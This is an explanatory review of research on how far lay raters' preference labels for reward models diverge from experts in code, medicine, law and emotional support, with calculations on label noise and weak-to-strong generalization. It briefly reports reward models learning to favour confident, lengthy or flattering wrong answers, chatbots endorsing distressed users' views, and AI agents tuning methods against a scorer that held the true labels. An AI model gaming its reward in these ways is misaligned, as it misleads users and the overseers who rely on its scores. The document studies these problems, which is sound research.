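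The same researchers also examined 8,433 HelpSteer2 answers with the top helpfulness rating. Their method produced 70 pairs in which a suspicious top-rated answer resembled a low-rated one. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of them, compared with 4 of 70 control pairs. The faults included invented citations and wrong dates, which the researchers think raters may have overlooked because the answers read fluently. A person can check a date or a citation without relying on Gemini's judgment, but Song and colleagues collected no new human judgments on the training data.

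### What happened when programmers judged code again

Code offers firmer evidence because some of its properties can be measured. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 18 software developers compared pairs of programs, with three judging each pair. The researchers determined the right answers using tests for correctness, a count of processor instructions for efficiency, and security-analysis software for security. Almost all the developers had more than two years' programming experience, and they spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task.

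The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores give half a point for each undecided pair, so they break down as follows:

| Property | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

On security, the developers seldom chose the vulnerable program and usually saw no difference between the two. If the form had forced a choice and they had guessed, about 40% of the labels would have favoured the vulnerable program. None of them reported low confidence on security, so their confidence ratings would not have revealed the problem. For an auditor, these developers are experts on whether a program works but not on whether it is safe from attack. The security standard is also imperfect, because the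 analysis software can miss vulnerabilities and GPT-4o wrote the repaired programs.

Two programmers re-judged users' votes for *BigCodeArena* and found less to correct. They agreed with the users about as often as with each other, so a disagreement with a user was no stronger evidence of an error than a disagreement between the two programmers. The remaining disputes were mostly over pairs of programs that both ran but handled input or error messages differently.

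### What happened when doctors checked medical labels

No published study appears to have had doctors re-label a large preference dataset made by lay raters. The closest work concerns labels that a language model helped produce. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts for the reference answers, and scripts had done the arithmetic. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value. In another, the question asked for a correction meant for high blood sugar, though the patient's blood sugar was low.

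The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times without access to the original labels. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. The original labels matched the physicians' answers in 10 cases (20%), and the new labels matched in 37 (74%). These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the most disputed cases. Only one physician worked on each case, so the study didn't measure how often physicians would disagree with each other.

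Ye and colleagues also measured how the errors affect training. They trained two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases. The first rose to 38.4% and the second to 51.9%. Training on the faulty labels therefore still improved accuracy, but by less than half as much as training on the new ones. The rewards came from comparing answers directly with a fixed label, without a reward model, so the gap may be a different size in preference training.

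A label that a doctor disagrees with may still be correct. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether treatment choices in 50 cases promoted, violated or did not affect particular values. They agreed with the benchmark's existing labels 70% of the time, but with one another only 59% of the time. They had helped to build or approve the benchmark, which may have raised the 70% figure. An auditor who had hired just one of them and counted every disagreement as an error would have marked about 30% of the labels as wrong, including many that another physician would have defended.

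## Do lay raters prefer fluent, confident answers that experts reject?

Lay raters do sometimes choose a well-written answer that experts reject, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- They cannot tell which answer is right, so they go by how it reads.
- They can tell, but they care more about style than about the error.
- They value something that experts undervalue, such as clear wording.

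The remedy depends on why lay raters prefer answers that experts reject. Raters who cannot detect errors need better ways to check facts, or experts need to replace them. Raters who notice an error but overlook it may only need different instructions. And if patients understand a plainly written answer better, a panel of doctors that ignores clarity is missing part of what makes an answer good.

A single vote for the worse answer fits all three explanations. To separate them, a researcher can ask the same raters to judge accuracy separately. If their accuracy ratings are as wrong as their votes, they probably can't tell which answer is more accurate. If their accuracy ratings match the experts' but they still vote for the worse answer, style is outweighing accuracy. The value of clarity is easiest to see when experts consider both answers equally accurate, especially if the researcher also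 tests which one readers understand better.

### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of 1,500 answers, and another group marked specific kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

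| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to the crowd | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. These figures exclude answers where the model refused the request. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is just two or three answers. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is much wider. But the researchers were not professionals in the subjects of the answers, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

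The crowd workers who marked errors were told to judge facts separately from other faults and to check them on Wikipedia or Google. Their counts were therefore low because they could not find the errors or did not look very hard, not because they preferred style to accuracy. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes reading both answers and checking each for seven kinds of error.

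The overall quality scores are harder to interpret. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Raters may have forgiven the errors or never noticed them, since the people who gave the overall scores were not the ones who had searched for errors. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), perhaps because raters reward confidence or because better answers tend to sound more confident.

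Raters' general impression of an answer can affect their judgment of its accuracy even when they rate accuracy separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. A confident tone could similarly raise factuality ratings.

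### Long answers with invented facts

Length had a similar effect in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023). They chose 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some versions contained factual errors, some contained language errors, and each kind came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 people the paper calls experts, who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not professionals in the subjects of the questions.

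The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that one kind of answer should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Comparison | Crowd | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| Long correct answer beats long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
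| Long answer with major errors beats short correct answer | 58% | 31% |

When both answers were correct, the two groups favoured the longer one about equally. They differed in how much they penalised errors. The crowd slightly favoured a long answer with major errors over a short correct one, while the more educated group chose the correct one about two times in three. The educated group judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so its figures are rough. By another measure in the paper, it was the least biased towards length, so the two groups' preferences for length may differ more than the first row suggests.

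Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy separately. The crowd rated short answers with major errors nearly as accurate as short correct ones (955 versus 963). So the crowd mostly missed the errors, rather than noticing and forgiving them.

A lack of knowledge does not easily explain this, though. One of the flawed answers recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone who read it carefully would have found it odd. The crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice, whereas the educated group spent about two minutes on each comparison, so some of the apparent benefit of expertise may come from reading the answers more carefully.

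A recruitment test in *LongEval* (2023) also suggests that care matters. Candidates had to detect errors planted in summaries. Crowd workers with good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The freelancers also agreed with one another much more (a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.15 for the crowd workers). They were skilled readers, and the test did not require expertise in a field such as medicine or law.

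### Medical and legal advice

Careful reading is not enough when the error concerns a drug or a statute. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions from a telemedicine site and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians graded the answers, and the researchers sorted them into "high accuracy" and "low accuracy". In one experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them:

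| Source of the answer | Rated valid | Trust (out of 5) | Ease of understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

Participants accepted most of the answers that physicians had doubted. The validity question asked them to judge the content directly, so this result suggests that they could not tell the answers were doubtful. But their preference for GPT-3 over the doctors may have another cause. The doctors' replies were harder to understand, and some were hasty notes full of typing errors, so lower ratings for them do not necessarily mean that participants were fooled.

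The accuracy labels in this study are also less reliable than they appear. The four physicians who set them knew the source of each answer, and three of them rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label. An answer could also receive that label because most of the panel had marked it "maybe", even if no one had called it wrong.

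*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers on 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Fifty lay people who did not know the source rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. ChatGPT's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants produced a smaller difference, 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 people who knew the source rated the two about equally.

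No independent lawyer graded the advice, so these results do not show that people preferred bad advice, but one of the questions illustrates why they might. Someone asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and explained the offence as if a law of that name existed. The lawyer wrote "I presume" and said the ticket probably came under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. The lawyer sounds less certain because he or she had noticed a problem with the question, but a lay reader could mistake the hesitation for weakness.

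Another 110 people did better than chance at identifying which advice came from ChatGPT. But in the medical study, people identified the source only about half the time, no better than guessing. People can therefore prefer a chatbot's style whether or not they recognise it.

### Emotional support

In emotional support, the disputed quality is often agreement with the user. *What Users Cannot See* covers replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people in distress. Its two counselling-trained annotators looked for several behaviours, including endorsement, or agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame. Then 94 lay raters looked for the same behaviours using a simplified version of the annotators' checklist.

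The two trained annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters noticed 18 of them (60%). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The raters had been told what to look for, so their misses suggest difficulty detecting endorsement more than a preference for it.

GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more often when told to act as a close friend than when told to act as a therapist. The same lay raters also scored the replies for helpfulness, giving the friend 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist 2.78, a difference too small to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. A reward model trained on these ratings would receive almost no signal that the two kinds of reply differed. Failing to notice endorsement is less clearly a mistake than missing a dangerous dose, though, because a user who feels badly treated may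 be right.

### When clear writing deserves the preference

Readers can also prefer a style that isn't confident. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared fact-checking articles by professional organisations with articles by three language models. Each of 99 readers saw five pairs of articles, chosen to be similar in length; the human articles averaged 351 words and the models' averaged 334. About 62% preferred the models' articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness.

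The models' articles expressed less certainty than the human ones, so a simple preference for confidence would have favored the human articles. Readers said they liked the neutral tone, focused presentation and accessible language, which are reasonable things to want from a health explanation. But the researchers did not have experts rate the same pairs, and they warn that a professional appearance may hide weak evidence. Although readers can judge whether an article is clear, they would need to know what it left out to judge whether it is complete.

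Detail can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that varied whether a model's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

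The researchers deliberately used difficult factual questions, so participants had little knowledge that could help them spot a wrong answer. Explanations could have a smaller effect on questions that people know something about. Still, the benefit of sources suggests that raters' inability to spot wrong answers depends partly on the information they are given. Whether they check the sources also matters, because they can otherwise treat a list of references as a sign of quality. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

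Experts and lay raters may differ most when a model doesn't know the answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the domain experts who tested a question-answering system for scholarly papers preferred that it admit it lacked the information rather than attempt an answer that might be unreliable. Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, however, gave cautious answers the lowest quality scores of any style. The comparison is loose because the instruction to be cautious also raised the rate at which models refused reasonable requests from 3.5% to 24%, and experts would presumably dislike needless refusals too.

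### Where lay people and experts agree

Lay raters and experts sometimes agree. In Wu and Aji's study, both groups ranked the long, correct answers first, and the lay raters ranked the long answers in order of accuracy, though by small margins.

Newer chatbots may also give lay raters and experts less to disagree about. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to patients' questions. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. The paper describes the two groups as generally aligned, although the physicians clearly favoured GPT-5 while lay people rated all three models about equally well.

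The agreement is less informative than it sounds because the groups rated different qualities. Physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, among others, while lay people rated trustworthiness, usefulness for taking action and ease of understanding. For GPT-5, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Accuracy, completeness and clarity all matter, so when they conflict, a doctor's preference alone does not settle which answer is better.

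Averaging over several lay raters can also bring them closer to experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on endorsement (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). But their average rating agreed with the average of the two trained annotators (a kappa of 0.41) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.40). This suggests that some of the gap between a single lay vote and an expert's judgment is random error, which extra votes can reduce. It does not make the lay raters equal to the annotators, because averages contain less noise than single ratings.

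Combining more lay ratings doesn't always bring them closer to expert ratings. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the crowd's median ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance and −0.35 for factual consistency with the source text. A negative value can arise when experts give nearly every summary top marks for consistency and the crowd gives lower ones, so it need not mean that the crowd preferred inaccurate summaries. But the crowd's ratings also failed to distinguish between the criteria, as ratings based on a general impression would.

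### How a taste for style enters a reward model

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices. Suppose that raters comparing two equally accurate answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, being longer then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to an answer's reward. Suppose also that on everyday questions these raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 80% of the time, so being correct adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. On questions about drug interactions, they can only guess which answer is correct, so being correct adds nothing.

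If the two effects simply add up, a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one as follows:

| Topic | Correct answer's lead in points | Chance that raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 | 73% |
| Drug interactions | 0 − 0.41 = −0.41 | 40% |

The raters have the same mild preference for longer answers on everyday questions and drug interactions. They know enough about everyday questions to choose a correct answer over a longer wrong one, but not about drug interactions, so the reward model learns to score the long wrong answer higher there.

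The preference can also spread to topics with few or no labels. Every answer has a length and a tone, so a reward model can pick up a pattern from thousands of recipes and travel plans and apply it to a question about blood thinners. A large enough model could learn that length matters less in medicine, but only if the medical labels reflect this, and they won't if the raters are guessing.

A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even if its raters had no preference for length. If raters choose the more complete answer and complete answers are usually longer, length will predict their choices, and it is much easier for the model to detect than completeness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets. We can't tell from that pattern alone whether raters preferred length itself or something correlated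 with it.

This makes the length bias hard to remove. The same paper reports earlier work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy at predicting preferences. On questions where raters favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Some of those raters probably chose the longer answer because they wanted the detail.

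The choice of training pairs also affects which qualities a reward model learns. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on different selections of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summary data and checked their scores against expert ratings of other summaries. The model trained on the pairs with the highest rater agreement matched the experts well on factual consistency (a rank correlation of 0.75) but poorly on coherence (0.35). With a representative mix of easy and disputed pairs, the correlations were 0.35 for consistency and 0.54 for coherence. So contractors' labels can teach a reward model to recognize qualities that experts care about, but keeping only the clear-cut pairs may improve how it judges one quality and worsen how it judges another.

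### Style biases measured in reward models

Researchers can look for these biases by changing an answer's style and checking whether its score changes. Some features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Confidence and vagueness are harder to measure because a change in wording can also change what the answer claims.

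*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions, and vagueness. Reward models and language models acting as judges chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. A preference for structure is not by itself a bias, since people may like lists too, so the paper also compares the models' choices with people's choices on pairs of answers that differ in these features. The paper's measure of the mismatch exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which means the models were not faithfully reproducing human preferences on those two features.

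The direction of a bias can differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and long versions of correct answers to mathematics questions, with the long versions averaging 477 words. An older reward model gave the long versions higher scores, but some state-of-the-art models penalised length, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected. An auditor who assumes that every reward model favours long answers could therefore make a newer one worse by correcting for a bias it doesn't have.

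*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which the voter chose a shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These votes show that public voters do not always prefer longer answers. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will do badly on these pairs. One that does well agrees with the voters, who may still have chosen a wrong answer. For an expert audit, pairs in which the expert panel chose the shorter, plainer answer would be more useful.

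Testing only one feature can also give false reassurance. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing a reward model's preference for length can push a policy towards other features the model rewards, most likely confidence and flattery. An auditor could write several versions of the same medical answer, with identical doses and warnings, and vary the length, tone and layout one at a time. Clinicians have style preferences too, so keeping the medical content fixed gives a cleaner test of style than asking the panel to ignore style.

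## Can a reward model be more accurate than the people who labelled its data?

A reward model can be more accurate than its raters if their mistakes are random, because it learns from many labels and random mistakes tend to cancel out. It usually cannot correct a systematic mistake, one that most raters make on the same kind of question, such as choosing the more confidently worded of two answers about a drug even when that answer is wrong. Adding more labels with the same mistake reinforces it.

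### Random mistakes shrink the scores but keep the order

Suppose a careful rater would choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*, but a random fraction *ε* of the labels record the opposite choice. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When the flip rate *ε* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*ε* is positive, so whichever answer was ahead stays ahead. For example, a pair with a true score difference of 1.2 has a *p* of 0.77. If 30% of the labels are reversed, A's share falls to 0.61 and the reward model fits a difference of 0.44, which is about a third of the true difference, but A still scores higher. At a flip rate of exactly one half, every pair looks like a tie, and above that the order reverses.

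Learning from noisy labels takes more data. With 30% of labels reversed, A's lead over an even split shrinks to 40% of its size, so a developer needs about six times as many labels (1/0.4²) to measure a close contest equally well.

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2*ε*, where *ε* is the flip rate. The formula fails when the rate is one half, because the divisor is then zero. But such a correction may not change which answer scores higher. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), flips were unrelated to the answers' features, and ordinary training already learned the right direction of preference on average. Correction could improve only the size of the score differences and the accuracy of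 the predicted probabilities.

The same shrinkage occurs with real preference data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing. If a model's original accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave 55%, barely better than guessing. The original labels also contained mistakes, so the true error rate was probably above 30%.

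A reward model can be more accurate than its labellers even when their random mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who err more often when two answers are close in quality, which is more realistic than a constant error rate. These raters still choose the better answer more than half the time on every pair, so enough labels recover the right order. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Performance followed the same trend with model size as without noise, though less tightly.

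### Systematic mistakes survive any number of labels

Averaging works only if raters are right more than half the time on each kind of question, not just across the dataset as a whole.

Suppose three raters judge a pair independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Now suppose the pair concerns a drug interaction that most lay people misunderstand, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104. Adding raters widens the gap:

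| Number of raters | Majority right, each rater right 70% of the time | Majority right, each rater right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 1.2% |

A reward model trained on many similar pairs takes roughly a majority vote across them. On the drug questions, its fitted score difference approaches ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, a confident preference for the wrong answer.

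Both effects can occur in one model. Suppose each rater is right on 70% of 900 everyday pairs and 20% of 100 specialist pairs. A single rater is then right on 65% of all 1,000 pairs. A reward model that learned the majority's choice on each kind of pair would be right on 90% overall, but it would be wrong on every specialist pair and so less accurate there than a single rater.

That model learned only from its labels. Real reward models start from language models trained on medical textbooks, and this training might help them avoid repeating their raters' mistakes.

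### Strong models trained on weak labels

OpenAI tested this possibility with a small language model in place of the human raters. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

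$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On reward modelling, where the task was to predict human preferences in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, recovering 10% would raise accuracy from 60% to 62%.

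Burns and colleagues left open what causes this difference. On the reward-modelling task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before the end of the first pass through the data because they began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised recovery by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought recovery to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

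The "correct" labels in the reward-modelling task were human preferences, so the experiment does not show whether a reward model can be right where its raters were wrong.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same. In one experiment, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes and ended up little more accurate. In another, the team took correct labels and reversed some at random until their error rate matched the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

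In an extreme version, the team added the weak model's answer to the end of every question, so the student could fit its training labels by repeating that answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

How systematic a labelling mistake is depends partly on the model that learns from it. Almost any model can learn the pattern if a rater always picks the longer answer, but a rater's mistakes about dosages are close to random noise when nothing in the text predicts them.

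Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models learn to predict what people will say by training on human writing. A popular medical myth appears many times in that writing, so a reward model may already be able to predict which answer someone who believes it would choose.

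A student model can become more accurate than its supervisor if the two have different knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this idea to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and supply harder ones from its earlier training. A reward model might similarly learn from lay raters that accuracy matters and use its own medical knowledge to judge which answer is accurate. The raters would have to reward accuracy often enough for the model to learn that rule instead of a simpler one about tone.

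### What newer experiments have found

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared human labels with labels that a model produced for itself. Their method searches for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On a dataset of chatbot answers, a model trained on single human judgments agreed with the majority vote of four people 65.5% of the time. The same model trained on its own labels agreed 68.0% of the time. Training on its own labels made the model better at predicting the majority vote, but may not have made it more accurate.

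A second task had factual answers. Five people tried to tell which of two blog posts a man had written and were right 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, the same as one trained on correct labels. A model can therefore be more accurate at a task than the people available to label it. The method failed to make the model prefer poems that mentioned the sun, because that rule was unrelated to what the model had already learned about good poems. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that such methods can also go wrong by picking up prominent features other than truth, and warns that without correct labels the failures may go unnoticed.

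Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that a model learned more from its own labels than from correct labels flipped at random to the same error rate, which complicates the distinction between random and systematic mistakes. They put the examples in a prompt instead of training on them, so the random flips may have had less chance to cancel out. Still, systematic mistakes do more harm in some datasets than in others, and the error rate alone doesn't show how much.

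*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which recovery on preference data rose sharply. Two Anthropic researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods for five days and recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that held the correct labels, so the search relied on information that is missing when nobody can check the answers. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, it improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

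Good recovery on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller models. With ordinary training, and tested on the same dataset, the larger models averaged 1.0 point below a model trained on the original labels. On other datasets of the same broad type, the shortfall was 6.4 points. Only about 1.2 points of that came from the weak labels, and the rest would have remained with the original labels. A reward model that does well on general chat therefore needs a separate test on medical or legal questions, whoever labelled its training data.

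### Why agreement cannot reveal shared mistakes

Two raters who are each right with probability *q*, independently of one another, agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two raters independently compare the same pair of responses, and each picks the better one with probability *q*, they agree 68% of the time when *q* is 0.8 and also when *q* is 0.2. A developer who sees only the labels therefore cannot tell raters who are usually right from raters who are usually wrong.

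Li and Cai (2026) prove a more general version in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. If each supervisor's judgment is the truth plus an error, then adding the same amount to everyone's error and subtracting it from the truth leaves every judgment unchanged. Comparing their judgments can therefore show how supervisors differ, but not an error they all share. The theory assumes a simple type of student and was tested only on synthetic data, but this argument applies to human raters too. Li and Cai also show that a limited number of correct labels can supply the missing information, and that the number needed depends on how much the existing judgments leave unsettled, not on the size of the student.

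For the 1,000 imaginary pairs above, three independent raters would on average vote like this:

| Votes | Everyday pairs | Specialist pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 309 | 1 |
| Split | 567 | 48 |
| All three wrong | 24 | 51 |

The raters are unanimous on 37% of the everyday pairs and 52% of the specialist pairs. Keeping only unanimous pairs, a stricter form of the filtering that many developers use, would reduce the error rate on everyday pairs from 30% for a single rater to 7%, but raise it on specialist pairs from 80% to 98%. The filtered dataset would look more reliable, but a reward model trained on it would learn the raters' mistake on specialist pairs more consistently.

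An auditor who sends only disputed pairs to experts would miss all 51 of those shared mistakes. Most disputed pairs are everyday ones, and extra lay votes would usually settle them correctly at much lower cost. Expert labels are most useful on pairs where lay raters agree but there is reason to suspect they are all wrong, for example because the question requires professional knowledge.

A few expert labels can reveal a large shared mistake. If lay raters are right only 20% of the time on some kind of question, a rater will agree with a reliable expert on at least five of ten such pairs only about 3% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, this will happen about 99% of the time. Smaller differences take more labels to detect, and labels from experts who share the raters' mistake will not reveal it.

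## How well do reward models match experts in medicine, law and code?

In published tests, the best model agreed with the reference standard on 87% of pairs for Chinese law, 69% for medical images and 60% for research proposals. Each team chose its pairs differently, so these figures don't show that law is the easiest field. In each test, the best model was a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge, so these scores are weak evidence about reward models trained on non-expert labels.

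### Chinese law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to tasks in Chinese law, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics based on reference answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the rubrics to mark most of the answers. The team paired answers whose marks clearly differed, and kept a pair only if a human checker agreed with the marks about which answer was better.

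Five master's students in law did the checking. They spent 560 hours on it, or about 25 minutes for each pair that was kept. That is a lot of time for a preference dataset, but the students were not practising lawyers, and they were instructed to judge mainly by the rubric. In effect, Gemini proposed most of the labels and a law student could reject them.

One pair concerns a company that has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. The preferred answer gives the daily surcharge (3%) and its cap. The rejected answer sets out a numbered procedure but omits the surcharge rate. A lay rater could easily choose the rejected answer because it is tidier and nothing in it looks wrong.

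The check on the writing tasks is weaker than on the others. Because these tasks come with long case files, the students also saw Gemini's reasons for its marks. When annotators independently judged 5% of the pairs, they agreed 96% of the time on writing and between 65% and 76% of the time on the other kinds of task. The samples are small, but seeing the same reasons from Gemini may have made the annotators agree more often. The STORM-AI guidelines warn about this "review bias".

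Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the models tested, at 86.9%. The best scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, at 78.1%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained its model family on 26 million general pairs, most of them labelled by machine.

| Task | Pairs | Claude Opus 4.7 | Best scalar reward model | Preferred answer's length relative to rejected answer's |
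|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 91.8% | 77.1% | 1.03 |
| Understanding | 228 | 81.4% | 70.6% | 1.18 |
| Analysis | 377 | 87.0% | 84.1% | 1.48 |
| Decision | 296 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 1.88 |
| Writing | 124 | 82.7% | 72.6% | 1.14 |

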